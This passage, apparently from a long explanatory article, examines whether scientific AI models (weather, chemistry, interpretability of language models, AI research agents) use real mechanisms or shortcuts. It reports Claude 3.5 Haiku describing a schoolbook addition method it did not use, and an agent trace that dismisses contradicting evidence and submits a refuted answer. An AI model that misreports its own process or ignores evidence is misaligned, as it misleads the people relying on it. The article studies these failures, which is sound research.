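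His results for light-emitting molecules are more convincing because the task was to predict a wavelength, which a model can't do by always answering "no". The bibliographic model's average error was larger than the chemical model's but smaller than that of always predicting the average wavelength. So a shortcut could account for some, but not all, of the chemical model's success.

Jablonka split most of his data at random, so materials from the same laboratory could be in both the training and test sets. He recommends also holding out whole research groups or later years. A model that depends on recognising laboratories should do worse on materials from a new laboratory. But laboratories specialise in different materials, so a model that uses real chemistry might do worse too.

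New experiments could separate these explanations. For example, several laboratories could make solar cells from the same composition. A laboratory's skill affects how efficient its devices are, so authorship may reliably predict the efficiency of that laboratory's next device, but this wouldn't show that the composition is good. Jablonka suggests encouraging such checks with "bug bounties", the rewards software companies pay to people who report security flaws.

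More powerful models are unlikely to solve this problem, because the shortcut is in the data. They might be even better at recognising a laboratory's style.

### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

Weather models are easier to test because physicists know a lot about how the atmosphere should respond to a disturbance. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) examines Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The paper tests whether the network learned something about the physics or only which weather patterns tend to follow one another.

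They began with an average atmosphere for the season. Pangu-Weather would normally turn this into changing weather, which would hide the effect of a small disturbance, so they cancelled that change at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average state) − average state] + added heating

Here N is Pangu-Weather's forecast for one time step. If the current state is the average state and there is no added heating, the terms cancel and the atmosphere doesn't change. Any change therefore comes from a disturbance the researchers added.

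In all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments with a weather model, the effects of a disturbance spread outward from its source, as they should. Real disturbances travel at limited speeds, so distant weather should not change at first. Hakim and Masanam had expected the model to fail because nothing in its training prevented a disturbance over the Pacific from instantly changing the weather in Europe.

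One experiment added an area of low pressure about five and a half kilometres above the North Pacific, but no wind. Air began to flow towards the low, reaching about 5 metres per second after an hour. The wind then turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation makes moving air do in the northern hemisphere, and after six hours it was almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. When the experiment was repeated on the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

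In another experiment, they put a weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic. It didn't develop if its pressure was less than about 5 hectopascals below that of its surroundings, but stronger systems rapidly grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air and started again with a strong system, it decayed. This is correct, because a hurricane gets its energy from condensing water vapour.

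Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics in these experiments. They acknowledge that they chose the experiments subjectively, that the agreement is mainly qualitative, and that they didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather also has weaknesses that their tests didn't reveal. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the model predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but was less accurate for rare storms that turned suddenly.

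### Storms stronger than any in training

A physical principle that holds for moderate storms should also help with stronger ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, another AI weather model, without any weather samples in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. As a control, they trained other copies after removing the same number of samples at random but keeping the strong storms.

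They then tested the models on 20 real Category 5 storms. The control copies forecast them fairly well, but the copies trained without strong storms did not. Their predicted pressures barely went below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms in this data fall below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary global weather and weak cyclones, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

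The reduced training data still contained many deep lows outside the tropics, but these storms get their energy differently from tropical ones and didn't help the models forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the models learned enough from strong tropical storms in another ocean to forecast some Category 5 storms in the affected region, though less well than copies trained on all the data.

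Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy this balance:

g × (∂Z/∂r) = V²/r + f × V

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, and r is the distance from the centre. On the right, V is the wind speed around the centre and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model had trained on all the data. So a model can forecast intensity fairly well while violating one of the main rules that govern the storm.

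These findings are compatible with Hakim and Masanam's. Their experiments showed that storms in Pangu-Weather, which had strong hurricanes in its training data, respond sensibly to moisture and rotation. They didn't test whether this holds for storms stronger than any in that data. The two studies also used different models, so the findings from one model may not apply to the other.

A more recent case is the storm that hit Dubai in April 2024, when the surrounding area averaged about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the successful models had learned from similar storms with as much rain or more in other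 parts of the northern hemisphere, which it calls translocation. It found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. This explanation is less firmly established than the one in the cyclone study, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computation.

In translocation, the models apparently used a relationship that holds in many places, which is more than memorising Dubai's weather. However, there is no sign that this relationship also holds at intensities beyond the training data.

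Some criticism of AI weather models is out of date. Earlier models often underestimated the intensity of cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, attribute this to coarse training data that blur a storm's strongest winds. They trained a new model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as the usual weather data, and it predicted intensity better than a specialised physics-based hurricane model. That is a major practical improvement, but because the records cover decades of strong storms, the result doesn't show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in them.

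Researchers also disagree about whether AI or physics-based models better forecast record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models do. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) replies that AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts predict record heat better than the leading physics-based system. This result doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a record for one town may be an ordinary temperature somewhere hotter, and a model could then forecast it correctly by translocation.

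Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 cyclones and found a similar mixture. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they compared in 2025, a recent model called FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based system did. Its strongest winds were still usually too weak. But its storms with lower pressure did have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data, even though FGN's training scored each variable at each place separately and never directly rewarded the relationship.

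Chalumeau and colleagues caution that such agreement doesn't establish what mechanism the model learned. A rank correlation is also a much weaker test than the wind balance, because it only requires deeper storms to be windier, whereas the balance determines how fast the wind should blow.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

A protein with 11 phenylalanines in one pocket doesn't occur in nature and might not fold properly. The ligand also binds in most of the training structures, and a co-folding model has to put it somewhere. Defenders of the model could therefore argue that Masters and colleagues showed only that such proteins are unlike its training data, and that it might still use the right principle for ordinary proteins.

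This objection is serious, but it works better against some conclusions than others. It does little to defend the claim that a model computes the forces between atoms, because those forces are the same in an unfamiliar protein. But the altered pockets don't refute the weaker claim that the model uses a rough version of the physics that works for natural proteins. Unfamiliarity alone might be expected to produce scattered answers, whereas these models kept giving the same answer as before the changes, which suggests that they relied on something the researchers hadn't changed.

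Researchers can make it clearer whether a model fails because it lacks understanding or because the altered input is unlike its training data. They could replace 11 amino acids on the far side of CDK2, which would make the protein about as unusual without changing the binding pocket, and see how the predictions change. They could also alter the input in small steps, as Masters and colleagues did with glucose, or use natural mutations with measured effects. Sun and colleagues avoided unrealistic inputs by testing on real storms and altering only the training data, though this required training 25 copies of the model.

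Passing a test with an unnatural input is often more informative than failing one. Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather with a low-pressure area without wind, which would be difficult even for a physics-based model because it would set off rapid oscillations. Pangu-Weather had no such state in its training data, yet the wind it predicted turned roughly as it should. A simple rule about familiar weather patterns seems unlikely to produce this result.

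The hurricane test without water vapour is weaker evidence of understanding. Hakim and Masanam say the model associates water vapour with the growth of cyclones. A model using only the crude rule that dry air has no hurricanes would also have passed, and it could have learned that rule from its training data, which contain plenty of dry air without hurricanes.

An unnatural input can't test a model if nobody knows the right answer. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would send it along a path like Hurricane Sandy's. The search succeeded, and the resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. This may be useful for emergency planning, but no such storm has been observed, so the forecast alone can't show whether the model is right about it.

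Even a clear pass shows only that the model handles the changes somebody tried. If the drug company's model correctly ranks maleic acid as more soluble than fumaric acid, it may be estimating the strength of their crystals, or it may be using a rule that of two molecules with the same atoms, the one with its acid groups on opposite sides of the double bond dissolves less. Testing more pairs of that type wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Testing the twisted molecules would, because the rule about double bonds doesn't apply to them, but the chemists would have to think of that test.

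## Interventions inside the model

Because the chemists own the solubility model, they can study its internal calculations as well as change its inputs. For any molecule, they can record the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way from input to output. They can also change any of these numbers and let the rest of the calculation run. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that brain scientists have nothing like this access. Even with it, finding out what a network computes is surprisingly hard.

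### Reading a variable and using it

The chemists might begin with a probe, a small program trained to recover some quantity from the model's activations. Even if the probe recovers the strength of each compound's crystal quite accurately, that doesn't show that the model weighs water against crystal. Activations hold a lot of information about the molecule, and the strength of the crystal depends on the molecule, so a good probe may be able to calculate it from whatever the network retains, even if the model is counting atoms.

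*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model has one added neuron whose value is +1 if the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. A probe can read gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron never affects the model's output because it has no outgoing connections.

The gap between what probes can read from a network and what the network uses is also large in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One step in this task is to work out how the objects of the two sentences are related, such as "bread" and "fresh bread". The researchers could read that relation with probes at nearly every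 location they examined, but changing the activations affected the answer in the right way at only a few of those locations.

So a test for use has to change the activations that seem to hold the variable and check that the output changes to match. Geiger, Harding and Icard draw on the philosophical literature for three criteria that a representation must meet. It must carry information about some property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Researchers can make a network's representation wrong on purpose. If the chemists replaced the model's value for the crystal strength of sugar with its value for uric acid, a model that uses the variable should predict that sugar dissolves poorly.

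Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their 2023 Othello experiment. They trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Then they paused the network mid-calculation, adjusted the activations until the probe read the opposite colour on one square, and let the calculation finish. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions mostly changed to fit the edited board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

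Li's team needed fairly complicated probes to read the board. Neel Nanda and others then found that a simpler linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, also works if it classifies each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move instead of by color.

### Swapping part of a calculation

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one variable to a whole algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with named intermediate steps and map each step to a part of the network. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input (the source), copy the activations from the mapped part, and paste them into the same place while the network runs on another input (the base). They make the same swap in the algorithm. If the algorithm predicts the network's output after every such swap, it is a causal abstraction of the network.

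Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm adds x and y first, stores the result in an intermediate variable, and then adds z. The researchers suspect that the network stores x + y in a particular place. They use 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. After the swap, the algorithm has 4 + 5 from the source and 3 from the base, so it outputs 12. If the network also outputs 12, that supports the hypothesis. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so the network is unlikely to output 12 by accident.

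This pair of inputs is a poor choice, though, because each number in the source is 3 more than the matching number in the base. Copying any two adds 6 to the total, so the network would also answer 12 if the location held x + z or y + z. With a source of 4, 1, 8, the answer would be different for each sum.

| What the location holds | Answer after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after copying from 4, 1, 8 |
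|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 8 |
| x + z | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

These are realistic rivals. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained to add three numbers. It compares these three pairings at each layer, along with the possibilities that the network has added nothing yet or has already added all three. Each algorithm alone fitted the network only partly, and the paper proposes combining several.

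Researchers measure the fit with a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tried

A score of 1 means the algorithm predicted the result of every swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses lower scores to measure how closely an algorithm fits. A location that does nothing can still score above zero. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the source and base have the same x + y about 7 per cent of the time, and in those cases the algorithm correctly predicts no change. When the output is yes or no, a location that does nothing can match the algorithm's predictions about half the time. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore identified the pairs in which the swap should change the answer.

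The researchers had to decide which activations to copy, and a single neuron seldom represents only one variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two checks, but they found both after rotating the axes, which means copying particular weighted combinations of neurons and leaving everything else unchanged. A computer usually finds the rotation by keeping the network fixed and adjusting the rotation until the results of the swaps agree with the proposed algorithm as often as possible. This makes the method practical, but the mapping is trained to pass the test.

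### How networks add

Addition suits these methods because people know several correct ways to do it. The small network that Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 adds modulo 113 by rotation, which is a compact trigonometric method. For two inputs a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score that behaves like this:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is a whole number that sets how far the angle turns with each step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably, but with k = 20 it scores 0.44. The network adds up the scores for a handful of values of k, which gives 13 a clearly higher total than any other answer. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses this method. Removing the components for those few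 values of k ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm.

Large language models seem to add differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several of them rely on a large collection of neurons, most of which respond to a narrow pattern, such as a sum within a certain range. Each neuron slightly boosts the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the largest total boost because it fits many patterns at once. For example, if some neurons boost answers between 90 and 100 and others boost answers ending in 5, the model will output 95.

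In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers had traced no such procedure. The reply has the same fault as the textbook explanation that the drug company's software prints. The trace is itself an approximation, because Anthropic's method replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute.

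The contrast between a tidy small network and untidy large ones has since become less clear. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models also use trigonometry to add, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the language model Llama uses base-ten addition even for cyclic concepts, where Nanda's clock-like method would seem natural. The two descriptions may overlap, since a model could get the last digit of a sum by turning an angle that comes full circle every ten steps. But they come from different models and tasks, so neither necessarily covers all arithmetic in language models.

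It is also hard to say whether a collection of narrow rules counts as a heuristic. Llama 3.1 gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, so together its rules cover that range well. But a researcher has to check where each rule stops applying, which the trigonometric method doesn't require. Sums of longer numbers could fall outside most of the rules.

### Several explanations of one network

A perfect score would be more convincing if only one algorithm could get it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is the case on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first without the second" and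 "the second without the first", and accepts either.

Researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no mistakes. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two proposed algorithms and looked for places in the network to map them to. They found 159 mappings with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

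These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a false explanation. But the problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

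Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of possible explanations, at least up to four tasks, as the earlier example of melting points would suggest. But more than one remained, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't identify a single explanation either.

In McCormick's terms, the network's output after a given swap may be identified even when the algorithm that produces it is not. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm does not determine where the network represents each variable.

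It is less clear how serious the problem is in large language models, because nobody can list all their circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that were generally true, the choice of circuit would matter little. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the functions of its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

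The level of detail also affects what researchers find. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs, but they were also much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task. If the chemists traced one prediction neuron by neuron, their account might therefore be accurate for that prediction but not apply to the next compound.

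### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues mapped variables directly to groups of neurons. The problem is larger when more complicated mappings are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on the mapping, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

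The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the base and the source from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select activations that make the network produce that output. The network appears to follow the algorithm because the mapping has carried out the algorithm's computation.

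Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the interchange score was 100 per cent even for untrained models that couldn't do the task, so the score isn't evidence that those models solve the task with the proposed algorithm.

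When researchers tested a mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it scored low, so it had learned something that worked only for familiar names. A mapping used to test whether a network relies on a heuristic can therefore rely on one itself.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which are too simple to carry out most algorithms themselves. As one of the language models got better at supplying the right name, its score with a linear mapping rose roughly in step, whereas its score with a flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tentatively take this as evidence for linear mappings but admit that they can't justify it formally. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a simple mapping may learn part of the task.

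*Parasite Features* shows that linear mappings can also fail. It proposes a deliberately absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1b, the language model tested, does not follow this rule, but its activations have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear mapping can link the two directions, so that copying the subject's gender from one sentence into another changes the verb. The swap then succeeds even though the model never connects gender with the number of the verb.

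That algorithm is too implausible to mislead anyone, but the same team's result on addition is more worrying because it concerns an algorithm that other researchers had seriously proposed. Under that proposal, Llama 3.1 adds the ones, adds the tens, and keeps a variable for whether to carry a 1. To test this, the team used 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, as the base, and 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, as the source. If the model has a carry variable, copying its value from the source into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find the variable, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one, and copying it changed the answers as predicted.

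The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the mapping had used. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it evidently didn't need them for addition. The mapping had probably joined a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one to an unrelated direction that changes the answer by 10. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left the accuracy at about 99.1 per cent, so the original two may contribute slightly. The researchers also acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that Llama doesn't normally rely on them.

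### Replies and further tests

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If an algorithm lets people predict and control a network's behaviour, they may not care whether another does so equally well. This point came up in an earlier dispute. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can succeed by activating a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap involving such directions isn't necessarily misleading. They added that the resulting explanation still allows prediction and control.

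That is a reasonable standard for steering a model, but it is not enough for the chemists, who want to know what the model does without any swaps. The carry variable gives excellent control over Llama's sums but would poorly predict which ones Llama gets wrong.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings people allow. They suggest that the choice is best explored through generalisation and prediction, which in practice means judging a mapping by new cases, as with the unfamiliar names. Other checks follow from the failures described above. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network, where the mapping should score badly. They can also delete the variable as well as swap it, since deleting a variable that the network needs should worsen its performance.

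Researchers can also check where ordinary inputs lie. *Parasite Features* moves activations around the plane that the mapping uses and records the model's output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects were already in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the absurd rule about gender, masculine and feminine subjects were clearly separated, but they all lay in a neutral zone and left it only when an intervention moved them.

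None of these checks is decisive, but a false explanation is much less likely to pass all of them than just to get a high interchange score.

### Stating the assumptions

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu think the problem starts earlier, when researchers make causal claims without saying what the claims depend on. Their 2026 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, proposes a reporting rule modelled on economics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another must say what would have to be true for their data to show it. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good score shows what changed when researchers intervened, but inferring a particular mechanism from that change requires further assumptions.

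A paper that follows the proposal would do five things:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
4. test each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

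For example, a paper claiming that Llama uses a carry variable would have to state its assumption that Llama raises the tens digit using the same direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one. Deleting that direction would be a fair test of the assumption. If the assumption failed, the paper could claim only to have found a way to change the answer by 10.

Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one person examined ten well-known papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section, but they had only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen one in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.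 Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The ten papers in the first audit weren't a random sample either, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, so the audits don't show how common the practice is.

The proposal doesn't depend on the audits, however. Lin and Liu answer researchers who may object that interpretability is engineering, and needn't meet the standards of causal science, by saying they can avoid causal language. They take more seriously the risk that the section on assumptions becomes boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a finding could overturn. Disclosure can't make an unidentified mechanism identified, but it would show readers which experiment to do next. Someone who had written down the assumption about the carry might well have tried deleting the direction before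 publishing.

### What this evidence covers

Suppose the chemists do all of this and find a variable in the solubility model that behaves like the strength of the crystal. When they copy its value from the run on uric acid into the run on sugar, the predicted solubility of sugar falls by about the right amount. The mapping also works for compounds that weren't used to find it, it fails on an untrained network, and deleting the variable makes the predictions much worse. This would be good evidence that the model balances the effect of water against the strength of the crystal, which answers the question about its process.

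They would still need other evidence that compounds dissolve for this reason, because an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the world.

But knowing the process is useful. If the chemists found an atom count inside the model, they would know to distrust its predictions for the flat compounds. If they found a variable that nobody had thought of, it might lead to a hypothesis about dissolving that they could test in the laboratory, much as a network led to the theorem about knots.

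All these tests require access to the activations. The chemists have that access for their own model, but a customer who uses a commercial language model to plan and run a study normally doesn't, and has to judge the process from what the system writes and does.

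## What the records of AI research agents show

Suppose the drug company's chemists ask a research agent to study the flat molecules. The agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to plan, run and report studies. After a few hours, it reports that these compounds dissolve poorly because their molecules pack tightly. The language model belongs to another company, so the chemists have to rely on the trace, which records the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and observations in order.

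An AI research agent's trace is better evidence of what the agent did than of how it reached its conclusions. The trace records the agent's tool calls and what they returned, but the written reasoning may not match the process the agent actually used.

### Graphs of hypotheses and tests

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In some domains the method is well known and the agent only has to carry it out, for example by setting up a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In others the agent has to form hypotheses. It might have to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer a hidden network of resistors from measurements between its terminals. Planning the synthesis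 of a molecule falls in between.

The study tested three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that formats a model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with its tool calls. The best agents came close to full marks on guided simulation tasks, but the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

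To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each of 626 ReAct traces into a graph in two passes. It first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. It had to support each label and arrow with a quotation from the trace. A program then searched the graphs for patterns, such as evidence with no arrow leading out of it.

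In one of these traces, an agent proposed that an unknown compound contained an isopropyl group, which has two identical methyl groups. It simulated the spectrum of that structure and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote that the compound therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. In the graph, an arrow marks the contradiction, but no arrow leads from the old hypothesis to a new one.

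The agent left evidence unused in 68 per cent of the traces, and 53 per cent contained a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26 per cent, the agent revised a hypothesis after seeing evidence against it. Only 7 per cent contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

### What the rates count

The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it. The other 74 per cent are therefore not all cases of agents holding on to refuted ideas. The results for each model, averaged over the domains, include a more direct measure of that failure.

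| Pattern found at least once in a trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted hypothesis in more traces than it left a contradiction unresolved. That is still a poor record for a scientist, but much better than one would expect from the headline figures.

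Claude was the strongest of the three models, yet it left evidence unused in the most traces. This is probably because a single instance is enough to count a trace, and Claude tended to make more tool calls, so it had more evidence to overlook. An agent that overlooked one observation in ten would overlook at least one in 34 per cent of runs with four observations, and in 81 per cent of runs with sixteen. Some unused evidence is also harmless, since a good technician following a known procedure ignores much of what appears on the screen. The rate was highest, at 82 per cent, in the domains where the agent only had to follow such a procedure.

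Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a subject and the annotator, which could have biased the annotations in its favour. The table gives no clear sign of this, since Claude came out worst on unused evidence and best on revision. A bigger concern is that the annotator was told to leave out an arrow whenever it was uncertain, and worked through each trace in short, overlapping stretches. Both choices make missing arrows more likely, and the program counts a missing arrow as unused evidence or an untested hypothesis.

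Three experts checked the model's annotations of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them. They were mostly confirming labels and arrows the model had drawn, which is a weak check for any it had missed. The experts agreed with one another 92.6 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues correctly explain that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same verdict. But the low kappa also means that when one expert marked an annotation as wrong, the others usually didn't.

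The three models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest from September 2025. Science News reports that agents built on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have not yet been tested on these tasks, although GPT-OSS-120B already writes out such steps. The rates should not be read as estimates for current agents. The method can be reused on newer agents, preferably with a different annotator and a count of how much of the evidence each agent ignores.

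### Better scaffolds and better starts

In their abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success to the base model (the language model without its scaffold) and 1.5 per cent to the scaffold. In the body, they attribute the 41.4 per cent to reasoning ability, which they estimated for each model in each domain from separate sets of questions. This differs from the effect of choosing one model over another, because a model can reason well about circuits and badly about spectra. Domain and task difficulty accounted for another 30.1 per cent.

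The low figure for scaffolds covers only two simple ones. Ríos-García and colleagues say they left out more elaborate designs, such as teams of agents that criticise one another's work, so their results can't support the abstract's general claim that better scaffolds alone will not repair the reasoning. The results do suggest that asking a model to write out its reasoning changes little, since that was a main difference between the two scaffolds.

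The researchers also tested whether a good start would help. They inserted part of an earlier run into the agent's history and let the agent continue from there. The software replayed the earlier tool calls so that the agent's environment matched this history. Some agents received the first one or two steps of a successful run, and others received all but the last one or two. A third group received parts of failed runs.

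In the domains with a known procedure, one or two good steps raised the success rate. In the ion, spectra and synthesis tasks, early steps made no difference, and agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run, which already contained most of the work of finding the answer. According to the abstract, the reasoning failures persist even with near-complete successful runs as context. But the reported results of this experiment are success rates, which did rise, and they can't show whether the agents had begun to handle evidence better.

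Success was also hard to repeat. For the ion and spectra tasks, an agent's chance of succeeding every time fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. This mostly reflects the low success rate, since an agent that is right half the time has a 3 per cent chance of being right five times in a row.

### A right answer with the wrong physics

The rates from the graphs combine runs that reached the right answer with runs that didn't, so they don't show how often an agent was right for the wrong reason. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Steven Young Eulig (2026) studied this directly with a simulated particle detector.

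The detector sits in ice and records light from passing particles. The agent had to find out whether the light's arrival times at a single detector could distinguish muons from electrons. It used a simulator in which the particle's path could pass between 10 and 25 metres from the detector. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path shines directly at the detector. Light from that stretch arrives almost all at once, followed by a little scattered and secondary light. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

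One good measure is the early fraction:

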